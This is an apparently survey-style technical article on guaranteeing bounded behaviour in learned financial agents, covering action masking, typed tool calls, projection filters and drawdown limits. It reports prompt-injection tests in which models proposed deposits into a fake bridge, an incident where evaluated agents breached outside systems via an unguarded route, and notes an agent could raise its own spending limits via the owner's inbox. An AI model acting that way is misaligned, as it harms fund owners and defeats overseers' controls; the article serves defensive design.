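# Guaranteeing bounded behaviour in learned agents that make transactions or set financial parameters

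## What these agents control and what it means to bound them

A learned agent in finance is software that makes transactions or sets financial parameters using a policy. The policy is a function, learned from data, that maps what the agent observes to the action it proposes. It may be a small neural network trained to trade or a large language model with access to tools. Some of these agents pay invoices and exchange assets, while others adjust the settings of a lending market. Bounding such an agent means guaranteeing that certain outcomes cannot occur whatever the policy proposes, such as a payment above a given size or a weekly loss above a given total.

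Software has advised on financial decisions for decades, but learned agents now execute them. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, observes that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any asset, whereas a payment instruction or a signed blockchain transaction immediately changes rights and obligations.

### Moving funds and changing settings

A blockchain is a ledger kept in matching copies on many independent computers. To change it, someone submits a transaction, which is an instruction such as "move 500 USDC from this account to that one", with a digital signature produced using a secret number called the private key. The computers can verify the signature, but they cannot check who made it or why. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, therefore describes signing power as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds it controls it, as with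 cash.

Many accounts on a blockchain belong to smart contracts, which are programs that are stored on the ledger and run exactly as written for every caller. USDC is a smart contract that records how many tokens each account holds. Each token is meant to stay worth one dollar.

An organisation might keep a treasury of 100,000 USDC and have an agent manage it. The agent reads invoices and pays suppliers, swaps USDC for other tokens when the organisation needs them, and lends out idle funds. Products for this already exist. Circle, the company that issues USDC, offers *Agent Wallets*, which let an agent hold funds and transact within spending limits that the owner sets. The agent cannot access the pieces of the signing key.

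A mistake by this agent is hard to repair. The network adds each agreed transaction to a shared history that later transactions build on, and no bank has a procedure for recalling the transfer. The recipient may send the money back, and the issuer of a token may be able to freeze it, but the sender cannot force either of them to do so. An oversized transfer, such as the one the agent Lobstar Wilde made, is not normally reversed.

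The other kind of action, setting a financial parameter, moves no funds itself. A lending pool is a smart contract where some users deposit tokens to earn interest and others borrow them. Because the contract cannot check creditworthiness, borrowers must lock up collateral, tokens worth more than the loan. If the collateral's recorded value falls too low relative to the debt, the pool permits liquidation, the forced sale of that collateral to repay the loan. The recorded value comes from an oracle, a service that supplies outside data such as prices to smart contracts.

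Someone must choose the pool's settings, and a learned agent can do it. Qu, Gogol and colleagues (2025), in *From Rules to Rewards*, trained one to adjust interest rates on historical data from Aave, a large lending protocol, though they did not deploy it. The usual rule that such an agent would replace depends on utilisation U, the share of deposits that borrowers have taken out:

borrowing rate = base + U × slope₁, for U up to a target U*

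borrowing rate = base + U* × slope₁ + (U − U*) × slope₂, for U above U*

The second slope is steep, so that borrowing becomes expensive when the pool runs low. Suppose the base is zero, the target 80%, the first slope 5% and the second 100%. At 90% utilisation, borrowers pay 4% + 10% = 14% a year. If an agent enters the second slope as 1,000%, they pay 104%. Every borrower in the pool then owes more, although the agent has spent nothing. Other settings can directly cause liquidations, as happened on Aave in March 2026. A cap on the agent's spending does not prevent these losses, because the money at risk belongs to other people and never passes through the agent's wallet.

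### Why good average behaviour is no guarantee

Training usually looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward. In the notation of Qu and colleagues, it maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s, γ discounts later rewards, and E is an average over the histories that might unfold. An average can be excellent while one of its terms is ruinous. A policy that gains 10 USDC on 9,999 actions and loses 50,000 on one more still averages a gain of about 5 USDC per action, and it has cost the treasury half its original balance in a single step.

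The rate-setting agent shows that a reward function can discourage behaviour without preventing it. Its reward includes a penalty proportional to the square of each rate change, but the policy will still make large changes wherever the other terms of the reward outweigh that penalty. In periods of market stress, one of its rates varied about 84% more than under Aave's own rule. Qu and colleagues interpret this as responsiveness, which it may well be. They also list the absence of hard constraints among the policy's weaknesses and warn that it may perform poorly in markets unlike those it has seen. They report that it reacted well in three crises, including the collapse of the exchange FTX in 2022, but all three were in its training data, so they are weak evidence of how it would react to the next one.

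More testing provides only limited assurance. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a thousand clean tests, that limit is 0.3%, and an agent that acts fifty times a day would fail about once a week at that rate. The calculation also assumes that live inputs resemble the test inputs, but an adversary will choose inputs that do not.

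An adversary can attack a language-model agent just by writing something the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) let two Claude models operate a wallet on a private test chain through ten tasks each, six of which contained planted instructions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake trading pool, but both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (a bridge carries tokens from one blockchain to another) after reading documentation that recommended it. Twenty episodes are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed, and the models knew they were on a test chain, which may have made them more careful. The result is still informative because the instruction to make the deposit looked just like a legitimate one.

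Unit errors can cause large losses even when no one is attacking the agent. If an agent reads an invoice for 500.00 as 50000, it can send half the treasury to a legitimate supplier in a transaction that is otherwise correct.

### The action, the state and the running total

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, give a formal model of agents on a blockchain that makes it possible to say what a limit covers. A state s holds everything on the ledger: balances, contract code, settings. A transition function δ takes a state and a transaction t to the next state, δ(s, t), and is undefined (written ⊥) if the transaction is invalid. A permission function then takes the agent, the transaction and the state together:

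P(a, t, s) ∈ {allow, deny}

Enforcement is complete if, for every agent a, transaction t and state s, P(a, t, s) = deny implies δ(s, t) = ⊥. This means a forbidden transaction has no effect on the ledger. P depends on the state because the same transfer may be acceptable on Monday but excessive on Friday if the agent has used up its allowance by then.

The model also has conditions on the outcome. A condition c maps a state to true or false, and a sequence of transactions t₁, …, tₖ is acceptable if every condition holds in the state that it leads to:

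c(δ*(s, t₁, …, tₖ)) = true

where δ* applies the transactions in order. As written, this examines only the final state. A floor that the treasury must never breach needs the same condition after each transaction.

With these pieces one can separate three quantities. Let V(s) be the value of the treasury in state s, and let the loss from a transaction be V(s) − V(δ(s, t)), leaving out genuine payments to approved suppliers. The owner might then impose any of these limits:

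- on the single action: no transaction may lose more than 1,000 USDC;
- on the state reached: the treasury must be worth at least 90,000 USDC after every transaction;
- on the total over a period: losses in any week may not exceed 5,000 USDC.

They sound similar, but an agent can satisfy one and violate another. Under the limit on single actions alone, a hundred bad transfers empty the treasury. Ghosh tested a subtler form of this with a malicious exchange contract on which each swap lost about 1.8%, within a per-transaction rule that allowed losses of 3% plus $25. Over 20 to 30 swaps, the unguarded wallet lost between $5,700 and $10,800. The per-transaction rule refused the first swap in one of ten variants. It refused none in the other nine, where only a separate budget of $5,000 per session limited the loss, to between $4,530 and $4,760. That budget resets each session, so an attacker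 can resume in the next one. If our treasury agent swapped its entire balance thirty times at that rate of loss, it would have about 58,000 USDC left.

Small actions can also lead to dangerous states. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives a clear example from conventional options trading. The seller of a put option must buy a share at a fixed price if the holder chooses to sell. Suppose a trader sells a put with a fixed price of $100, buys another at $95 as protection, and keeps a net $1 per share. One contract covers 100 shares, so the most the trader can lose is (5 − 1) × 100 = $400. Without the protective purchase, and assuming the same $1 of income per share, the most the trader can lose is (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900. The second order has fewer parts than the first and would pass any limit on the number of contracts that allowed the first. A dangerous state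 can also arise without any action by the agent. If the treasury holds a volatile token, a fall in the token's price can take the portfolio's value below the floor.

A floor on the state still permits a single loss of 10,000 USDC from a full treasury. It also allows losses to continue indefinitely if money keeps coming in. With 5,000 USDC of new income each week, the agent could lose 270,000 over a year and never go below 90,000. A floor set in tokens also doesn't guarantee a minimum dollar value, since a token can lose its peg, as USDC temporarily did in March 2023.

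The weekly limit allows the entire 5,000 to leave in one transfer and the whole treasury to leave in twenty weeks. It may also miss a position that has not yet lost anything but could, such as the unprotected option.

The limits imply less about each other than an owner is likely to want. A weekly cap of 5,000 also caps every single action at 5,000, but a cap on single actions limits the total only if another rule restricts how many actions the agent may take. Xia and colleagues require enforcement to hold even when an agent combines several transactions that are each permitted. Their formula checks one transaction at a time, so it meets this requirement only if the state includes a record of what the agent has already done, such as a running total, and the permission function uses that record.

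*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, notes that loose limits let large unauthorised transactions through and tight ones obstruct legitimate work. In Ghosh's simulation of five sessions with 40 harmless transactions each, the $5,000 budget blocked nine transactions because ordinary fees and price movements had already used it up.

### Where a check can sit

Between the policy's output and its effect there are four places to put a check.

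- In the policy itself. The designer can build the network so that its outputs encode only permitted actions. Training it to prefer permitted actions happens in the same place, but rules nothing out.
- Between the policy and the signer, the component that holds the key. Separate software inspects each proposed transaction, perhaps simulating it first, and rejects or corrects it before the signer signs.
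- In the account. A smart account is a wallet that is itself a smart contract, and it can refuse a correctly signed transaction that breaks its rules.
- In the protocol acted upon. A lending pool can reject a rate change above a fixed step, whoever submits it.

The broker Alpaca illustrates how much it can matter where a limit is enforced. According to Wang and Saxena, its interface for agents posts options orders without any confirmation, but the brokerage behind it rejects uncovered options at every account level. The worst order is therefore stopped only at the last of the four places. Another broker, tastytrade, requires a trial run before each order, but the same agent both requests the trial and redeems the resulting token within 60 seconds. This checks that the agent's two calls agree, but does not protect against an agent that is consistently wrong. Of the 22 systems in the study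 that can place options orders, ten enforce some limit outside the model before a trade, and four compute and enforce a maximum loss. Wang and Saxena worked from public documentation and code, so a broker may have controls they could not see.

Commercial wallets do not always enforce limits in one clearly defined place. Circle describes its limits as enforced at the wallet layer, but Circle's *Custom policies* says that Circle itself rejects requests over the limit. This suggests that the owner relies more on the company's service than on a rule stored on the blockchain. The product offers caps per transaction and per day, week or month, and Circle requires a code sent by email to change them. An agent that can read the owner's inbox may therefore be able to raise its own limits, in which case they do not bound it.

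Where a check runs also determines which state it examines. A check before signing examines the blockchain at that moment, but the transaction executes later, after other people's transactions may have changed prices, fees or even the code of the contract it calls. Xia and colleagues' model leaves this out because it assumes that transactions arrive one after another without competing for their place in the order. In Ghosh's tests, a guard that simulated each transaction before signing missed all 50 attacks of this type. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defences, so the result doesn't show how often such losses occur in practice. But the same gap affects any check made before signing, so a check has to run as part of execution, in the account or in the protocol, to bound what actually happens.

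### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it. It compares this to an operating system, which has to remain safe whatever an individual program requests. The paper's threat model treats forbidden actions the same way whether the model proposes them because of manipulation, error, misaligned objectives or anything else. An action that the system blocks before execution does not count as a violation.

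The guarantee depends on the correct operation of a set of parts called the trusted computing base. Its central part is a reference monitor, which permits or rejects each request according to explicit rules. For the treasury, the base would include the checking software, the signer, the account's code and the rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that leaving the model inside the base is a problem because a trusted base should enforce an invariant deterministically, while a model's behaviour is probabilistic and often hard to interpret. Adding a second language model to review the first does not remove the problem, because hostile inputs can exploit the second model too.

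One objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever contains them. The paper discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face during internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct internet access, but a shared service for downloading software packages could make outside requests on their behalf. The paper argues that containment failed because the check did not cover every route, and that the incident does not show containment must fail. That diagnosis seems right, but it offers limited reassurance because finding every route is the hard part. A treasury has such routes too. Ghosh's guarantee, for example, does not hold if the agent has the key itself, and it does not cover signatures that authorise a later withdrawal without passing through the guarded wallet.

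Nevertheless, if the owner of an agent governed by explicit rules narrows the set of permitted actions, everything that was forbidden before remains forbidden, as long as enforcement stays correct. Retraining a model does not guarantee this. The owner still has to choose the limits well, because a monitor will enforce a bad limit just as it enforces a good one.

Better training can still substantially reduce successful attacks, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. A well-trained model can also recognise risks that a fixed rule does not cover. When Ghosh asked a language model to review proposed transactions, it flagged every large swap submitted without a minimum price before anyone had exploited one, but it also refused the harmless examples. Training matters most for what happens inside the limits. If the treasury's owner accepts a possible loss of 5,000 USDC a week, the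 limits prevent the agent from losing more, and the quality of its policy determines how much of the 5,000 it loses.

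## Policies that can only output permitted actions

The earliest place to enforce a limit is inside the policy. The designer can choose an output format that cannot represent forbidden actions, or one that always gives them zero probability. The limit then holds whatever the network has learned, so poor training and hostile inputs cannot remove it.

### Masking forbidden actions

Suppose the treasury agent has three possible actions: swap its whole balance for another token, swap a tenth of it, or do nothing. Its network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂ and z₃ into probabilities:

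pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

In action masking, ordinary software replaces a forbidden action's score with minus infinity before the softmax converts scores to probabilities. For example, if a network gives three actions scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, their probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. If the first action is swapping the whole balance and a rule forbids it, masking changes the probabilities to 0, 0.62 and 0.38, because exp(−∞) is zero. The other two actions keep their relative odds, and the result is the same whatever score the network gives the full swap.

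Many programs use a large negative number in place of minus infinity. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the example of −100,000,000, which standard computer arithmetic turns into a probability of exactly zero. The number has to be large because with −10, the full swap would have a probability of about 1 in 96,000, and an agent that acts fifty times a day would choose it about once in five years. A mask can also fail by forbidding every action. If all three scores are the same large negative number, softmax gives each forbidden action a probability of one third. The designer should therefore keep a harmless action, such as doing nothing, available in every state.

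The mask matters during training too. Policy-gradient methods raise the score of an action that earned a reward and lower the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities. If the masked agent swaps a tenth of its balance and receives a reward of 1, training moves the three scores in the direction (0, 0.38, −0.38), so the masked action's score doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. They also tried choosing actions with the mask but computing the updates without it, which is an easy mistake to make. On their largest test map, these agents took 49% of the training time to learn the task, while correctly masked agents took 18%.

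### Penalties in the reward

A common alternative is to add a penalty to the reward, like the one on rate changes in the agent that Qu and colleagues trained. Such penalties, including that one, make violations rarer but do not rule them out. A larger penalty reduces violations further, but it can also stop the agent from learning anything useful.

Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalising them in a simplified strategy game where agents gather resources. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 per invalid action scored as well as masked agents. On three larger maps, the masked agents still reached a score of 40, but no penalised agent scored above 1. Most penalised agents learned to avoid invalid actions but achieved almost nothing else. The gap may be a different size for agents that manage a treasury, but one possible cause is not specific to games. According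 to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), when an unmasked network learns to avoid an invalid action in the states it visits, it also becomes less likely to choose that action in unvisited states where it is valid, because the two sets of states share features.

Training with a mask doesn't teach the network to obey the rule once the mask is removed. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from their trained agents, the agents on the largest map chose an invalid unit about 150 times in games of at most 200 steps. If an owner copies the trained network into new software without the masking code, the limit therefore no longer applies.

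Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, measured how well training alone can make agents follow investment rules. Their agents divided a portfolio among ten funds holding shares, bonds and commodities, under six rules that depended on market conditions, which a statistical model labelled each day as bull, bear or crisis. In a bull (rising) market, for example, shares had to make up 40% to 80% of the portfolio, while in a crisis the limit was 30%. One group of agents was trained with a conventional penalty in the reward, and another with a separate safety term in the training objective, based on the estimated probability that the agent's action would obey the rules. The test covered January 2021 to May 2026.

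| Method | Days in violation | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no constraint | 96–98% | 92–116% |
| Learned, penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 58.7% |
| Learned, separate safety term | 4.8% | 39.8% |
| Equal split, no learning | 7.2% | 69.5% |
| Fixed procedure that always picks a permitted portfolio | 0% | 58.1% |

The safety term is a clear improvement on the penalty, but its 4.8% violation rate is less impressive given that dividing the money equally satisfies the rules on every day outside a crisis. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the 97 crisis days, and the agents with the safety term still broke the rules on about a quarter of those. Giving the term more weight did not bring the overall rate below about 5%, and Yıldız and colleagues say that a production system would still need a separate check on each action. The fixed procedure could not break the rules, and it also earned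 more than the agents with the safety term. The returns come from a single period and leave out trading costs, so they are weaker evidence than the violation counts.

### Bounded numbers and small steps

A mask works on a list of actions, but many financial actions are numbers. To keep a number between a lower bound L and an upper bound H, the designer can pass the network's raw output x through a function σ whose value always lies between 0 and 1:

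setting = L + (H − L) × σ(x)

In the earlier lending pool example, an agent entered the second slope as 1,000% instead of 100%. If the output layer limits that slope to between 50% and 150%, the agent cannot output 1,000%, and the borrowing rate at 90% utilisation must lie between 9% and 19%. The software must still handle numerical failures, because σ of an undefined value is also undefined.

Bounds on the level still let the agent jump from one end of the range to the other and back. A designer can prevent this by offering only small steps. *Auto.gov* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) did this for a simulated lending protocol modelled on Aave. Its agent could only raise, lower or keep each pool's collateral factor, the fraction of a deposit's value that a user can borrow. With a factor of 0.8, collateral worth 10,000 USDC supports a loan of up to 8,000 USDC.

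The guarantee depends on the size of a step, which the paper does not give. With a step of size δ, k actions can move a setting by up to kδ. If the step were one percentage point, an agent could lower a factor from 0.8 to zero in 80 actions, and each training episode had 450 actions. Small steps therefore also need a limit on the setting's value or on how often the agent acts.

Even one small step can do harm. In *Auto.gov*, the collateral factor is also the liquidation threshold. A borrower with 10,000 USDC of collateral and a debt of 7,950 is safe at a factor of 0.80, but lowering the factor to 0.79 cuts the limit to 7,900, and anyone may then liquidate the loan.

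Xu and colleagues trained the agent in a market with three tokens, randomly generated prices and one scripted user who stood in for all depositors and borrowers. The reward was the change in the protocol's net position, which was its cash plus the loans owed to it, minus its bad debts and what it owed depositors. In some runs the user also attacked the oracle by inflating one token's price 200 times, then borrowed the other tokens against it and did not repay. Training took about 21 minutes on a laptop.

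In the well-trained episodes that Xu and colleagues present, the agent left the protocol with a larger net position than a benchmark that kept all three factors at 0.8. It also learned to set lower factors when attacks were possible, and usually gave the most volatile token the lowest one. However, they selected these episodes for their high scores, so the episodes do not show the agent's average or worst performance. The benchmark was also weak because it kept the volatile token's factor at 0.8, even though Xu and colleagues explain that a volatile token should have a lower factor than a stable one.

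The simulation leaves out many of the dangers of these settings. When a borrower could not restore an unhealthy loan, the program added outside money to repay it, whereas real liquidators have to find buyers for the collateral. The scripted user followed fixed rules and never learned to exploit the agent. Xu and colleagues propose adding more users and basing their behaviour on historical data. Attacks during training often bankrupted the simulated protocol, although the agent had taken only permitted steps.

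### Portfolios with several constraints

Portfolio allocation is harder because the permitted range for one number depends on the others. A portfolio's weights are the fractions of its value held in each asset. If the agent may not borrow money or bet against an asset, the weights a₁, …, aₙ must be non-negative and sum to 1. The set of all such weights is called a simplex, and a softmax output always lies in it. *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) uses a Dirichlet distribution, whose random samples also lie in the simplex.

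Most investors have further rules, such as a cap on one asset or a minimum for a group of them. Each linear rule has the form c₁a₁ + … + cₙaₙ ≤ b. Stacking the coefficients of all the rules into a matrix C and the limits into a vector b gives the permitted region:

A = {a : Ca ≤ b}

Such a region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. For three assets with caps of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, it is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Softmax alone can produce weights outside this triangle. For example, equal scores give each asset a third, which exceeds the second asset's cap of 0.3.

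One solution is to divide the money into pots that each have a simple rule. *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five assets, where at least 30% must go to assets 1 and 3 and at least 50% to assets 2 and 4. The method creates a pot of 30% that can buy only assets 1 and 3, a pot of 50% that can buy only assets 2 and 4, and a pot of 20% that can buy anything. A network decides how to divide each pot, and every possible combination satisfies both rules. The method can also enforce a maximum, because holding at most 15% in fossil energy means holding at least 85% in everything else.

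If the two groups share assets, money in the shared assets counts towards both minimums. When the minimums add up to more than 100%, at least the excess must go into the shared assets, so the method reserves a fourth pot for them. Minimums of 70% and 60%, for example, require at least 30% in the shared assets. Winkel and colleagues proved that the pots can produce every permitted portfolio and no others, but only for two constraints.

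The decomposition was tested on 100 random pairs of constraints, using 12 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index and cash. In a simulated market fitted to past prices, it earned an average of 32.7% a year, compared with 30.5% for the best of three penalty-based methods and 20.9% for random permitted portfolios. On actual prices from 2021, it earned 55.2% against 52.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The advantage in returns is uncertain, because the 2021 test covers a single strong year for stocks that had stayed in the index for over a decade. The guarantee follows from the proof regardless of these results.

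The same group removed the two-constraint limit with PASPO, described in *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024). PASPO chooses the weights one at a time. Before each choice, it computes the smallest and largest values the next weight can take while still allowing the remaining weights to satisfy every constraint. Each calculation is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with linear constraints.

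With caps of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The second and third assets can hold at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 between them, so the first weight must be at least 0.3. Its cap is 0.5, so it lies in [0.3, 0.5].
2. Suppose the policy chooses 0.35. The other two weights must then sum to 0.65. Since the third can be at most 0.4, the second must be at least 0.25, and its range is [0.25, 0.3].
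3. Suppose the policy chooses 0.28. The third weight is the remainder, 0.37.

At each step, the network outputs the shape of a probability distribution over [0, 1], and PASPO rescales that distribution to the permitted range. The network's output determines where in that range the weight is likely to fall, but it cannot change the range's limits. If the first weight is 0.3, the range for the second shrinks to the single value 0.3.

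The proof relies on the permitted region being convex, meaning that any mix of two permitted portfolios is also permitted. If one permitted portfolio has a first weight of 0.3 and another has 0.5, mixing them can give a permitted portfolio with any first weight in between. So whichever first weight is chosen within the range, the remaining weights can still be chosen to complete a permitted portfolio. Repeating the argument for each asset shows that every output is permitted. Winkel and colleagues also proved that PASPO can output every permitted portfolio.

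Choosing the weights in sequence initially favours the assets that come first. With seven assets and no extra constraints, drawing each weight uniformly from the range still available gives the first asset 50% on average, the second 25%, and the sixth and seventh under 2% each. Winkel and colleagues corrected this by setting the initial distributions to imitate uniform sampling from the whole permitted region. Without the correction, the agent learned more slowly and settled on a worse policy, although every action would still have been permitted.

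The experiments compared PASPO with six other methods on three tasks: a portfolio of 13 assets with five constraints, computing jobs shared among nine servers with five constraints, and an artificial problem with seven dimensions and 611 constraints. PASPO had the highest average reward on all three. The five methods that only discourage violations all produced some. PASPO and the sixth method, OptLayer, produced none. OptLayer moves a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one after the network outputs it. The experiments ignored violations smaller than 0.001, which is 100 USDC on a treasury of 100,000 USDC. An owner who needs an exact limit should tighten the rules slightly to allow for rounding.

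This guarantee requires extra computation. For 13 assets, PASPO has to find up to 24 minimums and maximums for every action, and Winkel and colleagues report that it does not scale well to very large numbers of assets. They also left state-dependent constraints for future work. This is a serious gap for financial agents, because an allowance shrinks as the agent spends it.

Later work handles changing constraints, with guarantees of varying strength. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) lets the permitted set depend on the state and uses distributions that assign no probability outside it. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a second network to turn random samples into permitted actions, but this learned conversion can make mistakes. *Efficient Action-Constrained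 Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) describes FlowPG, an earlier algorithm of this kind, which may still use a separate step to move actions back into the permitted region.

Some guarantees hold only after training ends. In the method from *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the deployed policy always takes the average action, which never bets against an asset. But during training, the method adds random variation that can produce forbidden positions. This is harmless in a simulation, but an agent that keeps learning with real money would sometimes break the rule.

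### Tool calls by language models

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. The model writes each call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token from a softmax over its vocabulary, so masking works here too.

Suppose the treasury's owner gives the agent a single tool, pay(supplier, amount), where the supplier must be one of twelve names and the amount a whole number of USDC from 1 to 1,000. In a typed tool like this, each argument has a declared type and range. The software running the model can mask every token that could not lead to a valid call. After writing "50", the model may add one more digit or stop. After "500", it has to stop, because another digit would take the amount above 1,000. As in PASPO, each choice must leave at least one permitted way to finish. Alternatively, the software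 can let the model write freely and reject any call that does not fit the declared types and ranges.

With this tool, an agent that misreads an invoice for 500.00 as 50000 cannot send the payment. But it can still misread an invoice for 5.00 as 500 and pay that amount, or pay the right amount to the wrong supplier. Both calls are well formed because the types restrict the form of a payment without checking which payment is due.

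A typed tool excludes more actions when its designer defines the arguments more narrowly. If the recipient can be any correctly formatted blockchain address, the tool accepts an attacker's address as well as a supplier's. Such a tool would allow the deposit into a fake bridge that both models proposed in Ghosh's tests. A tool that passes arbitrary instructions to any contract excludes almost nothing. Amounts also need a unit, since a limit of 1,000 tokens is $1,000 for USDC but $3 million for a token worth $3,000.

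The designer can narrow the choice further by having ordinary software fill in the details. If the tool takes only an invoice number and looks up the supplier and amount in the accounting system, the model can't get either wrong. The model can still choose the wrong invoice, and anyone who can add a false invoice to the system can still be paid.

### Where the guarantee stops

A limit on the policy's output covers only transactions that start from that output. If a language-model agent can also run a program that reads the signing key, the agent can sign a transfer without using the payment tool. An intruder on the same machine can do the same. To rely on masks or typed tools, the owner has to keep the key where no program, including the agent, can use it except through the restricted route.

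The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, not their consequences. A permitted portfolio can still lose value when prices fall, and price changes can move it outside the permitted region. For example, if a token's weight is at a cap of 0.5 and its price doubles while other prices stay the same, its weight rises to 0.67. Yıldız and colleagues assume that the agent always obtains the weights it chooses and that its trades do not move prices. In a thin market, the trades needed to reach a permitted portfolio may be costly.

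A region fixed in advance may exclude the action that a crisis requires. Under the rules that Yıldız and colleagues used, a portfolio must hold at least 40% in shares in a rising market and at most 30% in a crisis. No portfolio satisfies both rules, so an agent whose outputs encode only the first cannot comply with the second. Limiting an agent to small changes creates a similar problem. In the simulated oracle attack, where a token's price appears 200 times too high, a collateral factor of 0.80 lets the attacker borrow 160 times the collateral's true value. Lowering the factor by one percentage point reduces that to only 158 times.

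Letting the region change with market conditions helps, but the guarantee then depends on how well those conditions are identified. The fixed procedure recorded zero violations, but the test treated a day as a crisis only if the statistical model had labelled it as one. If the label comes late, the procedure may still hold 50% in shares when the crisis begins, and the test will record that day as compliant.

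## Filters that correct an action before it is sent

A restricted output format guarantees that an action has a permitted form, but its effect also depends on the account and the market. A safety filter is software between the policy and the signer that predicts this effect and replaces any action that looks unsafe. It can therefore guarantee a limit on the state, such as a minimum portfolio value, but only if its predictions are right.

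### From the proposal to the corrected action

A typical filter repeats the same steps for every action:

1. It reads the current state, including balances, prices and the highest value that the portfolio has reached.
2. The policy proposes an action, such as a new set of position sizes.
3. A model predicts the next state, often under the worst market movement that the designer considers possible.
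4. If the predicted state satisfies every limit, the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise, it finds the safe action closest to the proposal.
5. The signer signs the result.

Moving a point to the nearest member of a set is known as projection. If â is the proposed action and S(s) is the set of actions that are safe in state s, the filter solves

minimise (a − â)ᵀ W (a − â) over all a in S(s)

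where a is the action that the agent will carry out and W is a matrix of weights. With equal weights, the expression is the ordinary squared distance. A larger weight on one position makes the filter more reluctant to change it.

Suppose an agent can hold two tokens and must not lose more than 2 units of value in the next step. Token A could fall by up to 20% and token B by up to 10%, so holding a₁ of A and a₂ of B is safe if 0.2a₁ + 0.1a₂ ≤ 2. The policy proposes 12 units of A and 8 of B, which could lose 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2. The nearest safe choice is 7.2 of A and 5.6 of B, which could lose exactly 2. The filter cuts A by twice as much as B because each unit of A adds twice as much to the possible loss.

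The nearest safe action isn't always a sensible one. If an agent proposes to pay an invoice for 5,000 USDC under a limit of 1,000, the nearest permitted payment is 1,000, which does not settle the invoice. Closeness also has no useful meaning for addresses, so a filter can't replace an attacker's address with the supplier's by picking the nearest one. Projection therefore suits quantities such as position sizes, while a payment filter should usually reject the action instead of correcting it.

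### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how far a state is from the edge of the safe set. It is zero at the edge, positive inside and negative outside. In discrete time, where the agent acts at separate steps, the filter requires

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(sₜ), with 0 < α ≤ 1

where sₜ is the current state, sₜ₊₁ is the next one and α controls how quickly the agent may approach the edge. With α = 1, the next state only has to be safe. With α = 0.1, the agent can use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance in one step, so if h is 10 now, it must be at least 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. Because the right-hand side is never negative while the system is safe, a system that starts in the safe set stays there. This property is called forward invariance.

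The argument needs the true next state to satisfy the condition, but the filter can check only a predicted one. Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, proves a version that allows for errors. Suppose the prediction is never wrong by more than w, and h changes by at most K for each unit of change in the state. The filter then adds a margin ε of at least Kw:

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(sₜ) + ε

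The prediction error can reduce h by at most Kw, which the margin covers. For example, if the predicted portfolio value can be wrong by at most 0.5 and h measures value in the same units, a margin of 0.5 is enough.

The optimisation problem that Zhang prints leaves out the margin, so anyone implementing the filter has to add it. The theorem uses one error bound for all actions, but the error in a portfolio's predicted value grows with the size of its positions, so the bound has to be large enough for the largest position the agent may hold.

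### A guaranteed limit on drawdown

Drawdown is the fall from the highest value so far. Suppose a portfolio peaked at 100, is now worth 92, and has a permitted drawdown of 10%. Its floor is 90, and the cushion above the floor is 2. If the designer assumes that a risky asset can lose at most 20% in one step, the agent's position in it can be worth at most 2 / 0.20 = 10, or 10.9% of the portfolio. If the policy proposes to invest half the portfolio in the asset, the filter reduces the position from 46 to 10.

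A 20% fall in price would then take the portfolio exactly to its floor. But if the price falls 40%, the portfolio loses 4 and is worth 88. The drawdown is now 12%, so the guarantee has failed even though the filter's calculation was correct.

The choice of worst return determines how much the agent can invest:

| Assumed worst return | Largest position | Share of portfolio | Portfolio value after a 40% fall |
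|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 20 | 21.7% | 84 |
| −20% | 10 | 10.9% | 88 |
| −40% | 5 | 5.4% | 90 |
| −100% | 2 | 2.2% | 91.2 |

The last row does not depend on a forecast about the risky asset, because an asset bought without borrowing cannot lose more than its whole value. It does depend on the other 90 units keeping their value, which is not certain if they are in a stablecoin. Losses from betting against an asset have no such limit, because there is no limit to how far its price can rise.

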